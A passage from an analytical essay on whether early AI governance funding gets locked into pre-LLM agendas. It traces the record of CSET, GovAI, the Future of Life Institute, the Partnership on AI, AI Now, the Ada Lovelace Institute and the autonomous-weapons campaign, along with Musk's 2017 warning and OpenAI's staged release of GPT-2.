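- Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, became a director at the National Security Council. According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, he was later the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI.
- Ben Buchanan, an author of the GPT-3 study, also joined the National Security Council. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) introduces him as the White House special adviser for AI, and he was working there when President Biden signed the 2023 executive order.
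- Four other researchers began one-year government fellowships in 2022, at agencies such as the State, Defense and Commerce departments.

These careers support the adaptation argument, though CSET deserves more credit for some than for others. Matheny had already held senior intelligence posts and might well have joined the Biden administration without CSET. Khan's appointment probably owed more to CSET, because he had published there on the same subject he went on to handle.

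Reputation was useful outside government too. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted with three other members in November 2023 to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. She told 80,000 Hours that her standing in Washington had made her less vulnerable than colleagues whose careers depended on Silicon Valley. However, Altman returned within days, so independence from Silicon Valley did not give the board enough power to make its decision last.

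### The 2022 export controls

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The policy is also the most important government decision commonly attributed to an AI policy organisation founded before 2020.

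CSET had worked on China's access to chipmaking equipment for three years. An early memo identified "chokepoints", places in the supply chain where the United States and its allies could limit that access. Matheny recommended controls on the equipment to a congressional committee in September 2020. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021) discussed the security benefits of keeping China dependent on foreign chips. Matheny and Khan both worked at the White House by spring 2021.

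According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another White House official, told Alan Estevez over breakfast that they were planning "something big" and would need his help. Estevez ran the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The new rules followed about six months later.

This evidence is enough to show that a former CSET director helped to start the policy, but it is weaker evidence that CSET's research was necessary. Some further controls were likely even without CSET. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that the first Trump administration had been "on that same path". Officials around Matt Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, had worked to stop sales to China of the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and the administration had also restricted the Chinese company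 Huawei.

CSET described its own role modestly, saying in its annual letter for 2022 that it had "actively contributed to export control discussions". In July of that year, three months before the controls arrived, it had warned that earlier American controls on satellites had damaged the country's own industry. An organisation that had simply campaigned for controls would probably not have publicised that history.

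CSET's research also didn't match the policy. Toner said in 2025 that CSET had concentrated on chipmaking equipment, not chips. She explained that the effect of a ban depends on what the buyer does next. A country that can't buy American light bulbs will get them elsewhere, so a ban achieves nothing. But only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and replacing it would take many years. Without those machines, China would have to keep buying chips from America and its allies.

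Controls on chips work against that aim because they give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Toner thought the case for controlling equipment was solid, but considered the case for controlling chips more complicated. She also thought the debate about chips had distracted officials from enforcing the equipment rules properly. CSET's early research therefore gave the least support to chip controls, the part of the policy most directly aimed at AI.

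CSET most likely supplied some of the analysis and several of the people for the export controls, and probably made the controls better informed, earlier or both. That is not enough to conclude that CSET caused them. Eric Slesinger, a former government employee, plausibly described a small, fast-moving White House team in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, but he said he was guessing and had no inside knowledge.

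It is unclear whether this influence was beneficial. Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. But in September 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and the controls introduced the following month served that aim. They may reduce the danger from AI by limiting who can build the most powerful systems, or increase it by making China and the United States less willing to cooperate. Toner doubted that the controls had caused China's turn away from relying on American technology, because its leaders had planned for such measures since at least 2015. She also said that American officials had never agreed on the purpose of the controls. They first cited weapons and human rights, then advanced AI, and in 2025 some defined winning as selling more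 chips.

CSET began studying chips before anyone there could have known about ChatGPT. LLMs then made computing power more important, so CSET's research from 2019 became more useful with age, which matters for the dispute over lock-in. CSET chose well partly through good judgement, because nearly every kind of advanced AI needs chips, and partly through luck, because AI could have progressed through clever methods that needed far fewer of them.

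### GovAI and the Future of Life Institute

GovAI started as a small research group within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with grants from Open Philanthropy and others. Allan Dafoe, its first director, published its research agenda in 2018. Little of the agenda depended on one kind of AI system. It covered how AI might develop, how countries and companies might compete over it, and what good institutions for governing it would look like.

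GovAI's researchers became interested in language models in 2019, when OpenAI temporarily held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software flaw usually lets someone repair it, but they argued that the same may not be true of AI, because society can't protect itself from convincing fake text as easily as a company can update its software. In 2022, Shevlane's *Structured Access* used GPT-3 to illustrate a compromise, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets outsiders use it under conditions.

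GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021, and Dafoe moved to the AI company DeepMind. In July 2023, GovAI's Markus Anderljung and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, requirements to register and report them, and ways to enforce the rules, possibly including licences. The paper addressed several ideas that Muehlhauser had called unfinished that April. Some of the co-authors worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they had both technical knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

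GovAI redirected its work more completely than the other five organisations, and it had the least to give up. Its people also moved into government. Jade Leung, an early GovAI researcher, went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. In 2024 and 2025, Anderljung was a vice-chair in the expert group that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

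The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, also had a broad agenda, but it had campaigned through open letters since 2015 as well as funding research. In August 2021, it told the European Commission that the draft AI Act overlooked systems with many possible uses, such as GPT-3. The draft regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which makes little sense for a model that can both write a poem and sort job applications. The Institute raised this specific point about a new kind of technology more than a year before most politicians had heard of it.

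On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused.

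The letter did affect the political debate. In April, a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act cited it when they called for a world summit on AI. It also annoyed potential allies. The letter cited work by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers on the dangers of language models, but they replied that it ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers, in favour of imaginary future ones.

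The institute's underlying concern had hardly changed since 2015. In the letter, it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In October 2025, it organised another statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Many people considered this concern far-fetched in 2015, but by the end of 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject and OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. An organisation can therefore look adaptable partly because others have moved towards its original position.

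### The Partnership on AI, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The other three organisations focused mainly on AI systems already in use. They are a harder test because their agendas were closer to the pre-LLM ideas that the lock-in argument is about.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to agree on good practices with researchers and campaign groups. In 2019, it published ten requirements for the software that American courts use to assess defendants. That year, it also began discussing with OpenAI and others when researchers should withhold AI work, a question that GPT-2 had made urgent. Those discussions led to recommendations in 2021. In October 2023, the Partnership published draft guidance for companies that release foundation models. The guidance varied with a model's abilities and how the company released it. By 2025, the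 Partnership was working on how to detect failures in AI agents.

The Partnership on AI changed its subject several times but kept nearly the same method of bringing companies and critics together and publishing voluntary guidance. Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its corporate members. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance on foundation models as easily as voluntary guidance on anything else, so turning to LLMs would not have fixed the problem Access Now complained about.

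Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, after organising a symposium with the White House the year before. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative partly funded its early work, which dealt with biased algorithms, workers' rights, facial recognition and public agencies' use of automated decisions. In 2021, Whittaker and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, went to advise the Federal Trade Commission. Kak and West later returned to lead the institute.

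AI Now's first substantial publication on general-purpose models appears to date from April 2023. In it, Kak, West, Gebru and others argued that the EU should regulate such models throughout their development, and should not let companies escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The institute's annual report that month was about the power of the largest technology companies, as was its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*.

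AI Now is the clearest case of an organisation applying an old framing to LLMs. It had criticised powerful companies well before ChatGPT, and it treated chatbots as another of their products. But LLMs need so much money and computing power that a concern about concentrated power fits them at least as well as it fitted software used in courts. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI could still say that AI Now was locked into outdated ideas, just as someone worried about monopoly could say so of GovAI.

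The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with £5 million over five years. The institute's early work covered methods for auditing algorithms, surveys of public opinion on facial recognition and, in 2020, contact-tracing apps for COVID-19. In March 2022, it published an analysis in which the lawyer Lilian Edwards criticised the EU's draft law for treating AI as a finished product when many companies may contribute to one system. General-purpose models are an obvious example of such systems.

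The institute then published a lot of work on foundation models in 2023. It explained what they were, studied their use in British public services, and examined whether regulators could approve them in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In 2024, it examined the tests that companies and governments use to judge whether models are safe, and concluded that testing alone was not enough. By 2025, it was also studying AI assistants that act on people's behalf.

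The comparison with medicines was a substantive change, because it addressed what a developer should have to prove before anyone knows how people will use its product, a question that hardly arises for narrow AI. The institute developed the comparison from its earlier work on audits and public attitudes, which it could reuse. Its main funder was an endowed charity with broad interests, so the institute did not have to persuade a donor that facial recognition was no longer the most urgent subject.

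### How much six organisations can show

The records of these six organisations count against the second and third premises of the lock-in argument. None of the six was still confined to its founding agenda in 2023, and four had done some work on language or general-purpose models before the end of 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute followed in 2022, and AI Now within about five months of ChatGPT's release.

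Six organisations are a small sample, however. If each had an independent 61% chance of redirecting, all six would still redirect about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A perfect record is therefore just about compatible with the 60% threshold at which early spending breaks even when *m* is 2 and *h* is 0.5. A stricter count, which does not count CSET and AI Now as having redirected because they kept their framings, gives four out of six, or 67%. The threshold applies to money rather than organisations, and CSET had more money than any other organisation on the list except the Future of Life Institute, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies CSET.

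The six are also a favourable sample, since all survived. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after years of disputes with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Its staff and ideas had already spread elsewhere, but less famous groups may have closed without producing a successor like GovAI.

A larger field would have contained weaker organisations. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny combined the qualities it wanted "to a unique degree", and called the grant the best chance it expected for some time to fill this gap. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk thinks that CSET exists only because funders trusted Matheny. If they are right, a donor who spent $275 million to create five CSETs might have got one, plus four institutes with less experienced directors, fewer contacts and perhaps a narrower subject. But good practice can spread to organisations that would not have developed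 it themselves. Toner says that RAND and CSIS, a large Washington think tank, have since taken up methods that CSET made familiar, such as translating Chinese documents and analysing large datasets.

Flexible money probably helped as well. CSET's renewals were for general support, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had a patient main funder. None of the six depended on a large grant restricted to work on autonomous weapons or driverless cars, so their record is weak evidence of how a group with such a grant would have behaved.

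New money could also explain some of the change, most plausibly at the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it sold for more than $600 million, and its work on the AI Act grew from that year on. At CSET and GovAI, the new money seems to have followed the change of subject. CSET still had more than two years left on its founding grant when it published its GPT-3 study, three months before its large renewal. GovAI's first work on language models came before it became independent and expanded.

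It is less clear that the early organisations had more influence than newcomers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. A new group could evidently win public attention within a year. The early organisations had a bigger advantage in slower, less visible work, such as supplying officials with data on chips or drafting a code of practice.

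| Organisation | Founding agenda and money | First substantial work on LLMs | In 2023 | In 2025–2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2019) | AI and national security; $55 million from Open Philanthropy | GPT-3 and disinformation, 2021 | Explaining LLMs to officials; former staff in the White House | Security uses of AI, China, chips; some work on the most advanced models | New subject, same security framing |
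| GovAI (2018) | Long-term AI governance; grants from Open Philanthropy and others | Publication and misuse after GPT-2, 2020 | Proposals for regulating frontier models | Research on frontier AI; part in the EU code of practice | Full redirection from a broad agenda |
| Future of Life Institute (2014) | Dangerous technologies, including advanced AI and autonomous weapons; early AI grants paid for by Musk | General-purpose AI in the EU, 2021 | Letter calling for a six-month pause | Campaign for a ban on superintelligence | Original framing, which became more mainstream |
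| Partnership on AI (2016) | Good practices for companies; money from technology companies | Publication norms after GPT-2, 2019–2021 | Guidance on releasing foundation models | Detecting failures in AI agents | New subject, same voluntary method |
| AI Now Institute (2017) | Bias, labour and public accountability; foundation grants | General-purpose AI in the EU, 2023 | Criticism of concentrated corporate power | The same theme, applied to newer AI | Old framing applied to LLMs |
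| Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) | Data and AI in society; £5 million from the Nuffield Foundation | Criticism of the EU's product-based approach, 2022 | Foundation models in public services; approval before release | AI assistants that act for people | Gradual redirection, with methods reused |

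## The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, unlike those six organisations, was founded to ban a particular kind of machine, so it is a harder test of whether early staff would have changed subject. It is a coalition of groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and several other groups founded it in October 2012 and launched it publicly the following spring.

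### Thirteen years of talks

Governments took up the subject quickly. In 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). More meetings followed, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision.

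Many AI researchers supported a ban. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter compared them to Kalashnikov rifles because armies could make them cheaply and in large numbers, and warned that they might turn the public against AI in general. In November 2017, the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Stuart Russell in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online. The following summer, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind signed a pledge never to help build such weapons (Fortune, 2018).

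The diplomacy moved more slowly. By the end of 2018, 28 states wanted a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a treaty that August, but Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea opposed negotiations.

The campaign later turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In November 2023, the assembly's disarmament committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The assembly passed further resolutions with 166 votes in December 2024 and 164 in December 2025. The resolutions led to a report by the Secretary-General and a round of consultations in New York, but General Assembly resolutions can't oblige states to negotiate.

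UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the CCW held its Review Conference in Geneva that November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

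*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Supporters of a treaty first offered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still contained the word "negotiate". Russia objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions had disappeared. The expert group now has until 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

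Løvold works with Lex International, which favours a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes the outcome in much the same way. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

### What the campaign cost

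For its first five years, the campaign had almost no money of its own. It had no dedicated staff until 2018 and relied on its coordinator, Mary Wareham, a Human Rights Watch employee. Its early foundation grants included $25,000 from the Network for Social Change in 2015 and $25,000 from the Oak Foundation in 2017. Then several anonymous donors began giving through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, and the campaign raised its full 2019 budget of $1.2 million.

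The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) shows that the campaign spent $1.32 million in the year to March 2020 and $1.12 million the next year, when the pandemic stopped most travel. In the first year, about a third of the spending went on grants and other support for member groups, a quarter on outreach staff, and nearly a quarter on meetings and travel. The campaign had five staff in March 2021, and Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) names nine.

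These accounts leave out what members such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International spent themselves, so the full cost was higher. Still, autonomous weapons were not an expensive subject before 2020, despite their prominence. CSET's founding grant would have paid for the campaign for about 40 years.

The campaign's growth after the money arrived does fit the lock-in argument. It went from 68 member organisations in January 2017 to 174 in March 2021, and the new members worked for the same treaty. A donor who had given five times as much would probably have paid for more growth of this kind. But grants to campaigners in Ghana or Paraguay could not remove the Russian or American veto, so much of the extra money would probably have achieved little.

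There is less evidence that the campaign did harm by asking too early. In 2020, France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called a treaty "premature". By September 2025, France was one of 42 states that had declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Early pressure evidently did not turn the French government against a treaty permanently, though the American government still opposed one.

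### Why the campaign stayed with weapons

The campaign did not shift its focus to LLMs. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, it began a publicity drive on "digital dehumanisation", which presented killer robots as one example of the harm that automated systems can do. The timing was a coincidence, since it had adopted the phrase in 2020. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) mentions some social-media material on ChatGPT and a short article on the EU's AI Act. The campaign put far more effort into the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, for which it lobbied representatives of 171 countries.

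In 2025, the campaign extended its work to AI systems that help soldiers choose targets, but its director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote that its main objective, a treaty on autonomous weapons, "remains unchanged". So this campaign fits the second and third premises of the lock-in argument, that organisations keep their agendas and that they keep them until 2023.

The campaign had good reasons to stay focused on autonomous weapons. Its members, which numbered 301 by the end of 2025, had joined for that purpose and might not have agreed on another. Article 36, the British group that took over the coordination in 2021, had helped to develop two weapons treaties and two political declarations, but this experience did not obviously prepare it to test chatbots. Support for a treaty was also growing. The campaign counted 90 states in favour at the end of 2022 and 117 by March 2024, so 2023 would have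 been a poor time to change focus. Civilian regulators were not going to take over the problem either, because the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

The donors had not changed much. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that most of the money still came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and the campaign made finding other donors its priority for 2025. The donors who give through the foundation are anonymous, so outsiders do not know whether they would have objected if the campaign had changed its subject.

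The campaign probably didn't draw many people away from AI governance. Several of its leading members had long worked on landmines, other weapons or human rights, and would probably have continued with those subjects without this campaign. A much better-funded campaign might have drawn more people away by hiring machine-learning researchers and technology lawyers in 2017, some of whom would otherwise have been available to work on general-purpose models.

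### Attention to other risks

The best evidence that autonomous weapons drew attention away from other dangers comes from a comparison with other military uses of AI. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, wrote that autonomous weapons received much more media attention and funding than uses such as early-warning systems. The largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian questions, and the few people who studied anything else had even less money.

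Ruhl did this work for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes the neglected dangers. Commanders may have to decide too quickly, or may trust a machine's advice too readily. Complex systems may cause accidents that escalate. Military competition may also make countries less careful about AI safety, which was also a concern in the 2023 debate.

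But Ruhl's comparison doesn't show that the other subjects would have received more attention without the campaign. Ruhl thought autonomous weapons were neglected too, and some of the journalists and diplomats who took up the issue might otherwise have ignored military AI. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023, including at a series of international summits. A decade of talks about autonomous weapons did not prevent this and may have helped bring it about.

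There is even less evidence that work on weapons crowded out concern about general-purpose AI. According to SIPRI, the CCW's expert group met for ten days in March and May 2023. Most of its diplomats worked on disarmament and would not otherwise have written rules for chatbots. On 1 November 2023, the day the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, the General Assembly's committee voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Britain's House of Lords was completing an inquiry into AI weapons at about the same time. Governments could evidently deal with both subjects at once, at least when the public was interested in AI.

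Prominent scientists were scarcer than diplomats. Russell and Musk signed appeals against autonomous weapons and later the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and each appeal could have made them less persuasive. The 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter don't suggest that this happened. A proper test would compare press coverage of different AI risks before and after the campaign's main events, but nobody appears to have done one.

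### Robots in the public mind

The campaign encouraged people to think of robots through its name and through a robot mascot called David Wreckham, which its members took to the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin in March 2019. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal found that 25% of people in a British survey thought AI meant robots. However, Hollywood had been making films about murderous robots for decades, and a single survey can't separate the films' influence from the campaign's.

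Another survey suggests that people had not come to see AI risk mainly as armed machines. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans about 13 problems AI might cause. Respondents gave priority to privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation, all of which were still relevant when ChatGPT appeared.

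The campaign also had its own polls from the research company Ipsos:

| Date | Countries | Opposed to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62% |

*Slaughterbots* came out between the first and second polls, and the campaign received most of its early money between the second and third. The increases in opposition were small and may partly reflect the different sets of countries polled. Opposition rose in 13 of the 26 countries that Ipsos had polled in 2018, about as many as one would expect if opinion had drifted at random. These polls measured opposition to the weapons, not what people imagined when they heard the word "AI", so they are only indirect evidence. But a campaign that barely changed opinion about the weapons probably did not change the public's whole picture of AI.

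Officials do not seem to have had the wrong picture in 2023 either. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns.

### Diplomats and analysts who moved on

Some people who worked on autonomous weapons did move to broader AI policy, most clearly the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill. He chaired the CCW's expert group in 2017 and 2018 and led 125 states to adopt guiding principles on AI in weapons, according to Initiatives of Change's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. He went on to help lead a UN panel on digital cooperation. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, he became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and he later joined the UN's advisory body on AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*.

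By 2023, Gill was one of the few people who had persuaded governments that distrusted one another to agree on AI. But he had run the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry before the talks, and he worked for governments and the UN, not for the campaign. Donors deserve some credit for his experience only if their money helped keep the talks going.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is another example. He spoke at one of the campaign's events in Geneva in April 2018. In 2024, he published a study of how much computing power future frontier models would need and what this meant for regulating them. He was a think-tank researcher with broad interests rather than a campaigner, so his career fits the earlier evidence that such researchers change subject more easily.

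The campaign's contacts occasionally produced results beyond weapons. In March 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a resolution calling for meaningful human control over AI technologies in general. The campaign attributes this to lobbying by its African members, and says it was the first such resolution by a regional body of the African Union. The resolution would have given African governments a starting point for policy on LLMs, although there is little sign that it shaped their policies in 2023.

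So weapons work did build useful experience, but mostly among diplomats and analysts. A donor who wanted to build that experience in 2017 would probably have done better to fund advisers to governments and places at the talks than public campaigns.

### Language models and military decisions

A ban on killer robots has become more relevant to chatbots since 2023, when the two seemed largely unrelated. In February 2025, the German strike-drone maker Helsing announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that the companies planned to combine Helsing's military technology with Mistral's generative models.

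Companies had also become important in deciding what the armed forces could do with AI. In June 2018, after employee protests and consultations with the campaign's coordinator, Google agreed to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and promised not to design AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in 2025.

A similar dispute arose over LLMs in early 2026. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge describes Anthropic's policy against letting AI kill without a human "in the loop" as central to the dispute. That policy is close to what the campaign had wanted since 2013. However, Anthropic argued mainly that its models were not yet reliable enough, while campaigners also thought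 it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill.

The United States and China have also discussed human control. President Biden and President Xi agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the launch of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge says it helped pay for US–China dialogues on AI before the agreement, but that doesn't show that the dialogues caused it. In November 2026, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. The same month, the American delegation in Geneva opposed negotiations on a binding treaty.

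The framing was therefore not simply outdated. Heather Roff had a grant to work out what "meaningful human control" requires, and someone who had studied that question since 2015 would have had knowledge that both a company lawyer and a diplomat could use in 2026. The campaign's researchers had also compared governments' terms, such as "sufficient" or "appropriate" control, and found considerable agreement behind the different wording.

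The treaty itself fits LLMs less well, because autonomous weapons are usually defined by the absence of human intervention. If a language model recommends 50 targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, a person has intervened, and the weapon may fall outside the definition. The officer's actual control depends on how much time there is to decide, how often the model is wrong, and whether anyone can check the basis for its recommendations. The campaign made such systems a formal part of its work only in 2025, and its specialists in treaty law would have needed help from people who knew how language models fail.

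## Early warnings and early rules

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a treaty on one kind of machine. Other people asked governments to act on AI in general, years before ChatGPT, and their experience is better evidence about premature advocacy. Asking too early can do harm in three ways. People who give warnings can lose credibility, rules can write the wrong definitions into law, and campaigns can create opponents who stay organised afterwards.

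### Elon Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". According to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’* (Morris, 2017), he wanted regulators to make every company "just pause and make sure this is safe". He said shareholders would otherwise push each company to go faster than its competitors. He expected robots to take people's jobs, but he worried more about software on the internet that could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases.

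Higgins reports in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Musk proposed a new agency to find out what AI developers were doing, after which the government would write rules. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would suggest regulations "before we know what we are dealing with". His objection applies much more to the rules than to the agency, since an agency that gathers information is one way to find out.

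Experts were also critical. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI research institute, called Musk's concern a distraction from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, called it alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away. The writer Martin Ford considered the danger real but distant, and feared that early regulation would help China. Mark Zuckerberg also criticised Musk, and Fortune (2017) noted that Musk's tone became more pragmatic within weeks.

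Some of these critics wanted different regulation. Walsh thought governments should start with "the stupid AI we have today", meaning biased algorithms, killer robots, threats to privacy and the distortion of political debate. A donor who asked leading computer scientists for advice in 2017 would have heard much the same. This supports the first premise of the lock-in argument, that early money funds the agendas available at the time. However, privacy and political manipulation were still important subjects in 2023.

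On 13 September 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer hosted Musk and other technology executives, campaigners and sceptics at a private forum. Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised the risk of human extinction there, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand. During a break, Musk said it was important to have "a referee", which was close to what he had told the governors six years earlier.

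The Senate would probably have invited Musk whatever he had said in 2017, because he ran several large companies and had just started another to develop AI. A think tank analyst has only a reputation for good judgement to rely on, so the same prediction might have done them more harm.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI gave a more specific warning in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment.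 It was not sure the decision was right, and it knew other researchers could reproduce the model.

Specialists in language processing reacted mostly with annoyance. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed their complaints, including that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except publicity. Zachary Lipton (2019), on the blog Approximately Correct, thought that any of dozens of equally strong laboratories could have done the same work within a month or two. He agreed that machine-written text posed some risk to society but thought a publicity campaign was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked in a tweet that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies (The Next Web, *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*).

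People who worked on AI policy were much more positive. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* reports that they appreciated the attempt to set norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially dangerous. The difference matters for a funder because advocates who listen mainly to other policy specialists can easily miss how much they irritate engineers.

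The first version was only 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI's own review found no malicious use of the versions already available. By then, five other groups had replicated the full model.

Jack Clark, one of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement, briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. He argued that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors", according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) described the invitation as a sign that AI had grown from a "backwater" of policy into a concern of the major powers. A week later another signatory, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Yoshua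 Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). By then both Clark and Amodei had helped to found Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so officials had good reason to hear them despite the ridicule of 2019.

Looking back after five years, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that everything OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with far better systems, much later, and so far with less serious effects. He thought OpenAI should have backed each prediction with an experiment, as it had for fake news articles but not for impersonation. He also suspected that the slow release had backfired by giving other researchers a reason to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong.

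By his figures, training GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024, a drop of nearly two-thirds a year. A 2019 law restricting such models would have quickly become outdated, because five years later it would have applied to models a student could afford to train.

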